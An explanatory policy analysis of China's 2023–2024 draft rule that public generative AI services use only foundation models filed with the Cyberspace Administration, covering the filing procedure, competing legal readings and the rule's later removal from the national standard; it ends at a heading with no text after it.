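# China's draft rule that generative AI services use only foundation models filed with regulators

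## The October 2023 rule and the filing system behind it

On 11 October 2023 TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, proposed that companies offering generative AI services to the public use only foundation models filed with the authorities. (A foundation model is a large neural network, trained on broad data, that developers can adapt to many tasks.) In February 2024 the committee narrowed the rule to public services built on another company's model, and in May 2024 it left the rule out of a draft national standard. The final standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 and also omits the rule.

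The rule was one sentence long. How restrictive it would have been depends mostly on what "filing" (备案) involves, since Chinese filing systems range from simple record-keeping to something close to a permit.

### The committee, the regulation and the rank of the text

TC260 writes China's standards on cybersecurity and data protection. In October 2023 it was called the National Information Security Standardization Technical Committee; by February 2024 "cybersecurity" had replaced "information security" in its name. It works under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the Standardization Administration and the industry ministry, according to SESEC (2024), a European project that follows Chinese standards. The CAC regulates the internet and runs the filing system. Its officials have chaired the committee more than once. An agenda from SESEC (2026) lists a CAC deputy director, Wang Jingtao,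 as chairman, and USITO's *TC260 New Committee Opened To Foreign Participation* names a CAC vice minister, Wang Xiujun, as chair of an earlier committee of 81 members. The drafting organisations listed in TC260's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2024), the February version of the text, include the large-model developers Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Baichuan, SenseTime and Zhipu.

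The committee wrote that text to support a binding regulation, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (*生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*). The CAC and six other national bodies issued the Interim Measures on 10 July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August. They cover services that generate text, images, audio, video and similar content for the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and other institutions that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there.

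The filing requirement is based on Article 17 of the Interim Measures, under which a provider whose service has "public opinion properties" or the capacity for "social mobilisation" must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithms with the authorities. Xie Shipo and Zhao Pan, lawyers at the firm Han Kun, called these two duties the core regulatory requirement for generative AI products in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (2023), an analysis from the month the Interim Measures took effect. Article 7, on training, first requires providers to use data and foundation models "with lawful sources", but the Interim Measures do not explain what makes a model's source lawful.

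TC260's October text was a draft "technical document", which ranks below every kind of national standard. *What's in China's new national standard on GAI service safety?* (Geopolitechs, 2024) explains that the Standardization Administration issues national standards, both mandatory (GB) and recommended (GB/T), while TC260 issues technical documents by itself, often as groundwork for a national standard or as a stopgap where none exists. Technical documents are not legally binding. But *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*, also from Geopolitechs, places the October text among those that regulators want and companies widely follow, rather than those in which industry promotes good practice. The October text was the only official text with any detail on how to do the assessment that Article 17 requires.

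Though non-binding, the draft could have had real effects through the filing process. Under Section 4 of TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023), as translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, providers must assess themselves against every requirement before they apply to file, and submit the results with the application. For each clause they must record "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable". A company using an unfiled model would therefore have had to report its own breach to the authority deciding on its application. It could explain why it did not conform, and submit proof if it had reached the same level of safety by other means, though it is hard to see what proof would have worked for a clause about a model's filing status.

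### How filing works

Matt Sheehan notes in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment that Chinese authorities keep filing systems for construction projects, published books and the colour of cars. Most exist only to give the government a record. The CAC's system for algorithms began in much the same way, with a regulation on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022. Providers had ten working days after starting a service to enter their name, the type of algorithm, its field of application and a self-assessment report. Late that year the CAC extended the system to "deep synthesis", the Chinese regulatory term for AI-generated and AI-altered media. The Interim Measures then applied the same procedure, on the same terms, to generative AI services.

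Filing practice changed anyway. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* gives the fullest account in English. It was written by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, who interviewed Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. The lawyers had guided AI companies through filing and described a "dual registration system". A company normally starts with the ordinary algorithm filing. If it offers a generative product to the public, the authorities then ask for a second filing, which lawyers call the large-model filing.

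The ordinary filing is largely a formality. According to the Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies, the applicant first enters its details in the CAC's online system. After the CAC approves them, the applicant enters the details of the algorithm and the product, and submits a letter of commitment, a description of how it meets its responsibility for algorithm security, a self-assessment report and a text for publication.

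The large-model filing takes longer and passes through two levels of government. The Guangzhou guide divides it into six steps:

1. The company reports to the cyberspace office of its province and receives a filing form.
2. It prepares its documents from the form and the assessment criteria.
3. It carries out its own assessment, writes up the results and sets up test accounts.
4. It gives the documents and the accounts to the provincial office.
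5. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the model. If the model passes, the office sends the application to the national CAC. If not, the company revises its documents or adjusts the model, following the office's comments, and submits again.
6. The national CAC reviews the documents and the technology once more. It then either issues a filing number or requires the company to file anew.

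The documents include the filing form, the security assessment report, the service agreement for users, the privacy policy, the rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The company also gives officials information about the training data and how it moderates content. It must supply test accounts both with and without its additional moderation filters. The accounts without these filters let testers see what the model itself produces, so the company cannot rely entirely on a keyword filter over an otherwise unchanged model.

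TC260's text sets the test sizes and pass marks for the company's own assessment. In the February 2024 version, the company draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank that should hold 2,000 or more. At least 90% of the model's answers must be free of 31 listed risks, which include incitement to subvert state power, ethnic discrimination and the disclosure of trade secrets. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, records the same 90% and 95% thresholds for the October draft.

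A model that passes these tests in-house may still go through several rounds of further fine-tuning before the CAC is satisfied with its behaviour, Bit Wise found. The exact content of the official tests is not public, but everyone interviewed expected them to focus on content security. One lawyer said a company cannot really fail, since it can always adjust the model and try again, though some may keep doing so for a long time. The available figures do not show how many. The CAC counted 190 filed models by August 2024 but publishes no list of unsuccessful applications. The Chinese technology outlet 36kr estimated in May 2024 that about 45% of the country's 305 models had completed filing, but academic institutions had built 60 of the 305 and may never have wanted to launch them.

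Bit Wise heard conflicting accounts of whether provincial offices test models themselves or only forward the paperwork. In Guangdong the province does both, according to the Guangzhou guide, but practice may differ elsewhere. The lawyers also stressed that procedures kept changing. When TC260 published its draft in October 2023, the Interim Measures were two months old, and the first batch of 11 providers had completed filing only on 31 August, according to Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Companies reading the draft that month had much less information than the later guides provide.

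### Licence or registration

Two prominent scholars of Chinese AI policy have described the filing system in nearly opposite terms. Sheehan holds that regulators came to treat filing "more like a licensing regime than a simple registration process", withholding acceptance until they were satisfied that a model was safe. This began as an informal back-and-forth between companies and officials, and the October draft then set out specific tests.

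Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar quoted in Bit Wise, reports that the requirement became looser. Lawyers had observed that many AI firms no longer needed a licence before launch and only had to register their security assessments with local CAC offices. Zhang sees this as a sign that the government puts growth ahead of strict control.

The text of the law supports Zhang's view. The Interim Measures use the word for filing throughout Article 17 and cover administrative licences separately in Article 23, under which providers must obtain a licence where another law requires one. If Article 17 had created a licence, Article 23 would probably mention it.

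The evidence on practice favours Sheehan, at least for chatbots and other services open to the public. Bit Wise concludes that regulators get access to these products before launch and can keep them offline if dissatisfied. That conclusion rests on a small number of interviews, but the official Guangzhou guide supports it. Under the guide, a company gets its number only after passing technical review and must make changes if it does not pass. Such a procedure works as a permit, whatever its legal name. Zhang's lawyers may well have been right about the firms they had in mind, since the ordinary algorithm filing is light, many products need nothing more, and local practice was changing from month to month. But that does not mean a company launching a new public chatbot could simply send in a form.

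People outside the legal debate already spoke of licences. Xie and Zhao recount that on 31 July 2023 a major app store operator removed nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services and told the developers that they lacked the licences required to operate in China. When the October draft appeared, Jiang wrote in the *South China Morning Post* article *China proposes stricter curbs on training data and models* that developers would have to build on foundation models "filed with and licensed by authorities", although the draft mentions only filing.

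With filing as a de facto permit, the filed-model rule would have limited companies to models that developers had chosen to submit to the CAC's content tests and that had passed. If filing were only a record, the rule would have added just some paperwork and a short delay.

### The wording of clause 6(a)

The rule was clause 6(a), the first of the draft's requirements for models. It barred providers from using a foundation model for research and development unless that model was on file with the responsible authority. The committee gave the public two weeks to comment, until 25 October.

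Conventus Law links the clause to Article 7 of the Interim Measures, which requires the use of foundation models with lawful sources. Article 7 is probably the right legal basis, but the clause goes well beyond it. A company with a valid licence from a model's developer has a lawful source in the ordinary sense, even if nobody has filed that model in China.

The clause also restricts research and development, even though the Interim Measures exempt research and development that does not reach the domestic public. The draft's definition of "provider" partly resolves this conflict, because it covers only those who offer generative AI services to the public in China. A university laboratory with no public service could therefore have experimented with any model. On a literal reading, however, a company with one chatbot on the market could not have used an unfiled model even for an internal experiment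 unrelated to the chatbot.

TC260 also did not explain which models it meant. The draft defines five terms, including "training data" and "sampling qualified rate", but not "foundation model". The Interim Measures use the term without defining it either. A reader could not tell, for instance, whether a small model adapted from a larger one was itself a foundation model that had to be filed, or whether filing the larger one was enough.

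It is also unclear what filing a model means. Article 17 of the Interim Measures is about services, and section 4 of the draft likewise refers to an application for the online launch of a service. Neither text provides a way to file a foundation model by itself, before anyone has built a product on it.

Together these points make the clause circular for any company that develops its own models. Suppose a company already running a public chatbot trains a successor from scratch. The first stage of training produces a foundation model that is not yet a usable product. The company still has to fine-tune it to answer questions, test it on the question banks and correct its failures. All of this is research and development using an unfiled foundation model, which clause 6(a) forbids. But the company cannot file without an assessment report and working test accounts, and it cannot produce those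 without doing the forbidden work. The repeated adjustments that officials ask for during filing would also be development on an unfiled model.

TC260 can hardly have intended this. Other parts of the draft imply that companies develop models first and file them afterwards. Clause 6(b) tells providers to treat the safety of outputs as a main measure of quality during training, and clause 7(g) tells them to reassess a model after an important upgrade and then file again. A company following clause 7(g) would have an upgraded, unfiled model while it prepared the new application. A sympathetic reader could also argue that a company training a model is making it, not "using" it, so the clause covers only work that starts from an existing model. That reading would allow the first stage of training but not the second, in which the company fine-tunes its own finished but unfiled base model.

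The most natural way to avoid the circularity is to read the clause as covering only other companies' models, since a developer who takes a model from elsewhere can check whether it is on file. But the draft does not state that limit. Clause 6(c), on transparency, requires services with an interactive interface to disclose their use of "third-party" foundation models on the homepage or somewhere equally prominent, yet the drafters left out that qualifier two clauses earlier in the same list. They may have wanted the broader rule, or they may have been thinking only of third-party models and worded the clause carelessly. Oversight seems likelier because the broad reading fits the rest of the draft badly. The committee did add "third-party" to the clause in February 2024, but a company that had to plan its next model in October 2023 could not count on that change.

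## The case for the rule and the case against it

TC260 gave no reason for the filed-model rule in either version of the text. No known drafting notes (编制说明) explain it, and no named drafter has publicly given a reason. Every rationale for the rule is therefore an inference from the committee's other requirements, a risk framework it published in September 2024 (after dropping the rule), and the work of outside scholars and analysts.

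### Faults in the underlying model

The best argument for the rule is that defects in a foundation model can pass to the applications built on it. A developer first pre-trains the model on a very large body of data. Other companies then adapt it to a particular use, often by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller, more specialised set of data. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, explains in *人工智能基础模型安全风险的平台治理* (2024) that some methods of adaptation change only a subset of the model's parameters. Zhou argues that all downstream applications inherit the foundation model's defects, and that the company that designs and trains the model is well placed to deal with them at the source. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) also lists security flaws that pass from foundation models to the models built on them as a risk.

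The rule would also have closed a gap in the committee's data requirements. Both the October draft and TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (February 2024, in English translation) define training data to include the data for pre-training, the first and largest stage of a model's training. Providers must filter out all "illegal and unhealthy information", and they may not train on any source in which such information exceeds 5%. A start-up that downloads a finished model can do neither, because someone else has already chosen the data and trained the model. If the model is on file, its developer has at least submitted an assessment of that data. According to *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, by Bit Wise, Chinese industry analysts speak of "safe in, safe out", meaning that a model never trained on unwanted content will supposedly not produce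 it. On that view, a foreign model whose developer took no account of Chinese censorship is a poor base for a Chinese chatbot.

But the provider and the regulators would have tested the finished chatbot anyway, whatever model it used. The official tests may also be stricter than the published ones. Bit Wise cites NetEase, a Chinese technology company that sells compliance services, as saying that provincial offices often require higher scores than the standard does. NetEase advises developers to show that the model refuses at least 97% of the questions it should refuse, rather than the 95% in the standard, and to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 test questions instead of 2,000. A start-up might build a chatbot on Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download and adapt). If the chatbot passes those tests, regulators have about as much evidence that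 it is safe as they would have for one built on Baidu's model.

A defender of the rule could reply that tests on a sample of questions miss some problems. Bit Wise points out that the tests developers must run consist of plain questions and answers, with no deliberate attempt to trick the model into a forbidden reply. But a foundation-model developer's filing relies on the same kind of test, so both rounds could easily miss the same flaw. The foundation model's filing mainly adds the developer's records of its data. Several Chinese lawyers told Bit Wise that the requirements on tracing data are hard to enforce, and an anonymous technology worker in Beijing argued that companies may hide non-compliant data from regulators.

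Fine-tuning weakens the argument further. TC260's own October draft requires providers that find a problem in a running service to improve the model through methods such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers). If further training can repair a model, a start-up may be able to turn an unfiled one into a compliant service. Further training can also make a filed model less safe, so the base model's filing number is weak evidence that a chatbot built on it is safe.

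The risks also depend on what the chatbot is used for. Zhou gives the example of a company that uses a general conversational model for medical advice, leading users to misjudge their own health. Zhou doubts that anyone assessing a foundation model can cover all such uses. Outside auditors may not understand how the model works in a given setting, and the audit can then become a mere approval procedure that finds few real problems and adds to companies' costs. Zhou's article supports control at the source but also gives good reasons not to rely on it. An upstream check can provide some useful extra information, but that doesn't seem nearly enough to justify forbidding every model without one.

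Checking foundation models could also save work if one thorough assessment of a model replaced parts of many assessments of the services built on it. The October draft would not have saved this work, because it required the full assessment from every provider. The saving depends on a lighter procedure for services that use filed models. Regulators now offer one, called registration, to public services that directly call a filed model. This gives companies a reason to choose filed models without forbidding the others.

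### Responsibility for a fault

Filing also gives regulators a known company to approach when a model goes wrong. Zhou writes that responsibility is hard to assign when several parties have trained and deployed a system whose decisions nobody can fully explain, and that differences between national laws make it harder. If a start-up blames Baidu's model for its chatbot's forbidden answers, the CAC can summon Baidu, but it would have much less power over Meta if the chatbot were built on Meta's model.

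The rule might even have helped some start-ups. Developers of proprietary models may refuse to share details with customers and may use contracts to shift their own responsibilities onto those customers, according to Asia Society's *China’s Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, an issue paper on the developments of 2023. A small company without those details cannot easily meet its duty to explain how its service works. If the developer had to file, regulators would get the information directly.

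Still, the CAC can always reach one known company, the provider of the service. Asia Society notes that the Interim Measures put upstream developers and downstream application builders in a single category of "providers", with the same transparency duties. A provider that has downloaded an open-weight model can retrain it to repair a fault without the developer's help. One that uses a model through an API, a programming interface to the developer's own servers, usually has far less control and must wait for the developer to act. The argument from responsibility is therefore fairly strong for models behind an API but much weaker for Llama, the open-weight model that the rule's critics were most concerned about.

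The duty to use models with lawful sources slightly strengthens the case for the filing rule, because a company can check whether a model is on file far more easily than whether its source is "lawful". But regulators could have provided that clarity by listing the kinds of licence they accept, including Meta's licence for Llama.

### Dependence on American models

Patrick Zhang, who writes Geopolitechs, suggested a possible strategic motive in March 2024, when the February text came out. The rule might be a signal, Zhang wrote, that the government did not favour start-ups building on Llama 2, because China needs its own "sovereign LLM" (large language model). Open models could help such companies earn revenue, but in Zhang's view relying on them risked making China as vulnerable as it had been in semiconductors. Zhang cited no evidence from inside the committee.

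Some circumstantial evidence supports this explanation. In February 2024 TC260 added a clause requiring a supply chain security assessment of the hardware and software underlying generative models. In its framework that September, it warned that export restrictions by "certain countries" could disrupt supplies of chips, software and tools. But the framework does not include foundation models in that list, and it was published too late to be good evidence of what the drafters thought in October 2023.

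Chinese companies did depend on American models at the time. The best-known case is 01.AI, a start-up founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee. In November 2023, when the company was eight months old and valued at $1 billion, its system topped a leaderboard for open-source AI, according to *China’s Rush to Dominate A.I. Comes With a Twist* (Mozur, Liu and Metz, 2024) in the *New York Times*. Lee presented the system as an alternative to Meta's Llama, but 01.AI had used Llama's architecture, the design of the network, and trained the system with new data. The February 2024 article described the case as typical of a "newfound reliance" on American systems, primarily Llama, and reported that many in China openly admitted this reliance. It lasted at least until July 2024. When OpenAI cut off China's access to its systems that month, Chinese programmers fell back on open models, which then mostly meant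 Meta's, according to *China is spending billions to become an AI superpower* (2025), a *New York Times* article reprinted in The Star.

It is much less clear how many companies the rule would have hurt. Patrick Zhang wrote that it would hurt "many" start-ups using Llama 2 if regulators really enforced it, but gave no number. The case of 01.AI also shows that companies could rely on Llama in different ways. A company that borrows an architecture and trains its own parameters has made a new model, and the February wording covered only models from third parties. A company that fine-tunes Meta's parameters is in a weaker position. Under a strict reading, it would have had to switch to a filed model and repeat its fine-tuning and tests, which would have been easier for a large company than for a start-up with one product.

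The comparison with semiconductors is also imperfect. A foreign chip maker can stop deliveries, but Meta cannot take back a copy of Llama 2 from a server in China. Washington could, however, restrict access to later versions. By May 2024, Geopolitechs reported, Congress was advancing legislation that might restrict or even ban the use of American open-source models by Chinese start-ups. That gave China a reason to build alternatives, but it was a poor reason to give up Llama in the meantime, since a strict Chinese ban would have immediately caused the loss its supporters feared. OpenAI's withdrawal in July 2024 mattered less to Chinese programmers because they could still use open models.

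The government also had less restrictive ways to reduce the dependence, such as supporting open models. Asia Society observes that open models keep companies from wasting resources on training many similar systems, and let firms that can't afford to train their own enter the market. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence was already using government funding to develop open models that permit commercial use.

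Chinese developers have since overtaken Meta without the rule. DW reported that by 2026 Alibaba's Qwen was the most downloaded family of open-weight models in the world, ahead of Llama, with around 700 million downloads. Dependence on foreign models now worries the US government too, and DW reported the same year that President Trump was threatening to block American access to Chinese models. Nobody could have counted on Qwen's success in October 2023, but it is evidence against the fear that access to Llama would keep Chinese developers from building competitive models.

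### Why foreign developers would probably not have filed

The rule's text treated domestic and foreign models alike, so Meta could have tried to file Llama. But it had little reason to do so when Chinese start-ups could download the model for free, and it had no clear way to file without a public service of its own in China. Other American companies were avoiding Chinese regulation altogether. OpenAI had reportedly begun to block users in mainland China to avoid falling under Chinese law, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, an analysis of the first draft of the Interim Measures.

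Many small open-source developers are independent researchers, hobbyists or students, and Asia Society warned that duties such as algorithm registration could be too burdensome for them. This concern applies equally to Chinese and foreign developers.

A supporter of the rule might welcome the result, arguing that companies should not build public services on models whose makers will not answer to Chinese regulators. That argument is coherent, but it concerns control over developers more than the safety of models. The rule would have barred a well-behaved model whose developer saw no point in filing, while allowing a mediocre one from a Chinese company that had completed the procedure.

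### The drafters and the public reaction

Companies that already had filed models to offer had the most to gain, and several of them helped write the text. The 35 organisations that drafted the February version include Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, iFlytek, Baichuan, SenseTime and Zhipu. Jiang reported that the government had approved services from all of these except Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud shortly before the October draft appeared. A rule that kept start-ups from using Llama would have turned some of them into customers of these companies. The February wording suited established developers particularly well because it exempted their work on their own models and restricted only companies that build on someone else's.

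Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent heavily influenced earlier standards from the committee, TC260, according to Best of AI's *China has a new plan for judging the safety of generative AI*, a summary of an October 2023 article in *MIT Technology Review*.

None of this proves that the companies wanted the rule, let alone proposed it. The October draft does not list its drafters, so it is unclear which companies took part when the committee first wrote the clause. Only the narrower February version lists the companies, and its list also includes universities, the property platform Beike and several state bodies, one of them a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The committee also included officials, some from the police, according to Reuters' *China proposes blacklist of sources used to train generative AI models*. An official who cared about censorship or foreign dependence could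 have wanted the rule without any prompting from Baidu.

Alibaba helped draft the rule and sells its own models, but its public position on training data supports an argument against the rule. In an April 2024 article quoted by Bit Wise, the company asked regulators to avoid excessive control "at the input end", leave room for technological development, and place more restrictions on output. The same reasoning favours testing the finished service over restricting the model underneath.

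Early commentary on the rule was muted. In October 2023 Jiang reported it as one of the draft's main features, without quoting any critics. Conventus Law also described it without objection, though its lawyers objected to other requirements, such as written consent for facial data, which they thought lacked a clear legal basis. Responses were sharper after the February text. In March 2024 Patrick Zhang called the prohibition "a big deal", but expected the document as a whole to help the industry by clarifying the requirements. Bit Wise found that Chinese lawyers disagreed about whether a company could still get approval for a foreign model after enough fine-tuning. In May, Zhang wrote in Geopolitechs of "substantial questioning" of the restriction by China's AI industry and many experts. Zhang did not name them, so it is unclear whether the start-ups that used Llama led the criticism or whether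 developers with filed models joined in.

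## The February 2024 wording and whether it banned foreign models

TC260 kept the filed-model rule in its final technical document, TC260-003, but narrowed it to public services built on another company's model. The document is dated 29 February 2024 and, according to SESEC, was officially released on 4 March. Before then, the main drafters held several closed-door sessions where Chinese and foreign companies could ask questions about the draft, but told them to send formal comments by email. Representatives of foreign companies told SESEC that a few of them had objected, but SESEC does not say whether any objection concerned clause 6(a). TC260 did not explain why it reworded the clause.

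### The two versions of clause 6(a)

The English below comes from Georgetown's translations of the October draft and the February document, and the Chinese from TC260-003 itself.

| | October 2023 | February 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| When the clause applies | The provider "uses a foundation model to carry out research and development" | The provider needs to "provide services based on a third party's foundation model" (如需基于第三方基础模型提供服务) |
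| What it requires | The provider "shall not use a foundation model that has not been filed" | The provider "shall use a foundation model that has been filed" (应使用已经主管部门备案的基础模型) |

The change from a prohibition to a positive duty makes no practical difference, since both clauses bar providers from using an unfiled model. The duty is also still a requirement, because clause 6(a) uses 应 ("shall"), the word TC260-003 uses for requirements, rather than 宜 ("should"), which it uses for recommendations.

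The much more important change is the new condition, "provide services", which replaced "research and development". TC260-003 defines generative AI services as those offered to the public in mainland China, so under the February wording a company with a public chatbot could test Llama in-house, or build a Llama product for customers abroad, without violating the clause. This exemption more likely came from Article 2 of the Interim Measures, which already exempted research with no domestic public service, than from the EU's AI Act. Patrick Zhang suggested in Geopolitechs that the Act, then still under debate, might have inspired the exemption, because it exempts systems built only for scientific research and development.

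The words "third party" excluded a company's own models from the clause, which ended the circularity of the October version. TC260 also dropped the instruction to file again after an important upgrade and kept only the duty to repeat the safety assessment. It did not define "third party" or specify whether the term covers a parent company, so a subsidiary that builds a chatbot on its parent's unfiled model could argue that the model is in-house.

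TC260 defined a "foundation model" as a deep neural network trained on large amounts of data for general purposes and adaptable to many downstream tasks. Llama 2 clearly qualifies, while a network trained only to transcribe speech probably does not. The definition sets no minimum size or computing power. The hardest case is a model that a start-up has made by fine-tuning Llama. Such a model is usually still general enough to be adapted further, so it may be a foundation model too, but the definition doesn't establish whether it is a new model belonging to the start-up or an altered version of Meta's.

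### The strict reading and the lenient one

Patrick Zhang read the clause as prohibiting unfiled American open-source models in public services. Trivium China's *Security standards for AI tell devs to ditch foreign models* (2024) gives the same reading in its headline but opens with the question of whether Chinese developers will be allowed to use foreign models. On this strict reading, a company could not offer the public a chatbot built on Llama, however much it had changed the model.

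Some Chinese lawyers read the clause more leniently, according to Bit Wise. They agreed that a company could not offer a service based directly on an unfiled model, but they thought a company that fine-tuned such a model sufficiently could still get the new version approved by showing that it met the requirements.

The two camps therefore disagreed only about modified models. On either reading, the wording would have barred a start-up from offering an unmodified copy of Llama as a public chatbot, and an app from sending users' questions to an unfiled foreign model through an API.

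Neither reading depends on where a model comes from. Clause 6(a) does not mention foreign models, and an unfiled Chinese model was just as unusable as Llama. "Ban on foreign models" describes the probable effect of the strict reading, since foreign developers had little reason to file. Under the lenient reading, once one Chinese company had filed its own version of Llama, other companies could have built on that filed version. The burden would have fallen on whoever filed first, and the rest of the market would have been fairly free.

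### When a modified model stops being a third party's

The phrase "based on" (基于) favours the strict reading. In ordinary usage, a chatbot made by fine-tuning Llama is based on Llama. Lawyers who read the clause leniently in effect added the word "directly", which it does not contain. TC260's own definition also supports the strict reading, since it describes foundation models as things that developers adapt. If the clause did not apply to adapted models, it would not cover the most common way of building on a foundation model.

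The lenient lawyers have a better argument based on the words "third party's". At some point a modified model must become the work of the company that modified it. 01.AI, which trained its own parameters, had clearly passed that point. A start-up that only adds a system prompt and a keyword filter has not made a new model. Other companies fall in between, with some adjusting a small share of the parameters on a few thousand examples and others continuing to train all of them on a large body of Chinese text. TC260-003 sets no threshold, and Bit Wise's lawyers did not say how much fine-tuning was "sufficient".

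Even if a start-up could claim the model as its own, it would still have to meet the data requirements. TC260-003 requires a provider to check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand, of which at least 96% must be free of the listed risks, and to run automated checks on at least 10% of the data, with a pass rate of 98%. A start-up using Llama does not have Meta's pre-training data, so it could sample only the data it had added. Officials might accept that, but they could also object that a company unable to account for most of its model's training has not really made the model its own.

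The assessment procedure gave officials some room to be lenient. A provider that breaches a mandatory clause gets an overall result of "partly meets the requirements" rather than failing the whole assessment, and TC260-003 does not bar it from applying to file with that result. Under a provision added in the February text, a provider that has taken steps towards a requirement but not yet met it can describe those steps and its plan for meeting it later. A start-up could in principle have admitted that its base model was unfiled, submitted good test results and promised to move to a filed model.

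Whether officials would have accepted such an application is unknown. Jia Kai of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, one of the document's named drafters, wrote a policy brief, *厘清算法安全（影响）评估制度逻辑，加快提升人工智能治理水平*, for a research centre at Tsinghua University. The brief does not discuss clause 6(a), but it lists the use of the assessment results as an unanswered question. Jia also writes that the document's effect depends on how regulators, developers and outside assessors understand and apply it, and argues against treating it as a rigid frame.

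Later practice gives both sides a little support. AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, an undated commercial guide, includes fine-tuned models among those that need their own filing, as the lenient lawyers supposed, but this does not mean that the underlying model may be unfiled. Peking University asks anyone who has fine-tuned a pre-trained model to name the original, state whether it is domestic or foreign, and give its filing number if it has one, on its *校内大模型项目登记表* (2026), a form for registering large-model projects on campus. The university thus treats the original's status as a separate fact even after fine-tuning. But the form has boxes for "foreign" and "not filed", so the university evidently expects some projects to use such models. Both documents probably describe the system without the rule, and neither comes from the CAC.

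No service offered to the public and built on a foreign model is publicly known to have completed filing. Such a case would be the best evidence for the lenient reading. According to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), 748 services had completed national filing by the end of 2025, so one might expect at least one example if filing with a foreign model was easy.

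Such a service could also exist without anyone outside the company and the CAC knowing. The October draft required providers to disclose third-party foundation models. TC260-003 only recommends it, though providers must still give users a summary of their models and algorithms. Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) reports that the CAC requires launched applications to show the name of the AI model and its filing or registration number. A start-up that had renamed its version of Llama could comply without mentioning Meta, and it would have had good reason not to disclose the connection while lawyers disagreed about whether its product was allowed.

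A company's foreign ownership is a separate issue from its model's origin. In November 2025, Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025) announced the approval of a virtual assistant from Mercedes-Benz's Chinese sales company. The assistant uses Skylark, a model from Douyin, the Chinese company behind the video app of the same name. The filed-model rule had been dropped by then, so it cannot explain the choice of Skylark. The case shows that a foreign company can complete filing, but it does not show whether one could do so with a foreign model.

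The wording better supports the strict reading for any model that a company has only fine-tuned. Some officials might still have tolerated what the lenient reading allows, especially for extensively retrained models, but a start-up could not have relied on that without first asking its provincial cyberspace office.

### Four cases under both wordings

The table assumes that nobody has filed Llama.

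| Case | October 2023 wording | February 2024 wording |
|---|---|---|
| A start-up fine-tunes Llama 2 for a public chatbot | Forbidden, including the fine-tuning itself | Fine-tuning allowed. Launch forbidden on the strict reading; possible on the lenient one if the start-up changes the model enough and files the result |
| A laboratory studies Llama without offering a service | Allowed, unless the same organisation also runs a public AI service | Allowed |
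| An app calls a filed Chinese model through an API | Allowed | Allowed |
| A company launches its own new model | Forbidden on a literal reading, because the company must develop the model before it can file | Outside the clause, but the company must still file before launch |

For the laboratory, the new wording only removed a risk that depended on whether its owner also ran a public AI service.

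The app that calls a filed model has the easiest position under both texts. Its developer can check the model's filing number and record "conforms" for clause 6(a). A developer who fine-tunes that Chinese model can still record "conforms", because the underlying model is on file. AppInChina's guide indicates that the fine-tuned version then needs its own filing, so the developer may face much the same procedure as a start-up using Llama, but without having to argue about whose model it is.

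The February clause does not apply to a company that has built its own new model, though its chatbot still has to pass the same official tests as any other public chatbot. If the company's engineers started from Llama's parameters to save computing costs, the model does not count as its own, and the company is in the same position as the start-up in the first row.

The February wording let that start-up build a prototype on Llama 2, show it to investors and test it internally, whereas under the October wording it would have breached the rule on the first day of fine-tuning. It could now put off choosing a base model until it wanted to launch. It then had to either repeat the work on a filed Chinese model or apply with the Llama version and hope that its provincial office agreed with the lawyers who read the wording leniently.

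## Why the rule was removed, and what filing requires now

TC260 released the filed-model rule in final form on 4 March 2024, in its February document, but left it out of its draft national standard on the same subject, dated 17 May. The draft has no clause on whose foundation model a provider may use. Geopolitechs called this the draft's most significant change. TC260 has not publicly explained the removal, so any reason given for it is an inference.

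### The May 2024 draft and the 2025 standard

In the February draft, the chapter on model safety opened with the clause on third-party models. In the May draft, translated by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), the chapter instead opens with an instruction to judge training results largely by the safety of the output. The committee also deleted its definition of "foundation model" and kept the term only in a recommendation that services with an interactive interface disclose their use of foundation models.

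The finished standard appeared on 25 April 2025, and TC260 posted it online on 30 June, according to CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity technology—Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), the Chinese text of the standard, groups its model requirements under training, output, monitoring, updates and the computing environment. None of them restricts the choice of base model. Under Appendix B, which explains how to check each requirement, assessors examine technical plans, training records, security audits and test results, but they do not check whether the base model is on file. The word for filing (备案) appears only once in the standard, in an introductory statement that the text supports "filing management", testing and assessment.

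The May 2024 draft also moved the 90% pass mark for safe answers to an appendix "for reference", but the committee put it back among the requirements in the 2025 standard. So the committee was willing to tighten the text again after the May draft, but it still left out the filed-model rule.

The deletion had little formal effect at first because it was made in a draft, and the national standard took effect only on 1 November 2025. Until then, the February document, which still contained clause 6(a), remained the latest text in effect on the assessment. Some companies may have followed the new text earlier, since TC260 planned pilot trials in which companies would assess themselves with help from a technical support group, according to SESEC's *China's Latest Progress on National Standards for Generative AI Security*.

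### Objections from industry

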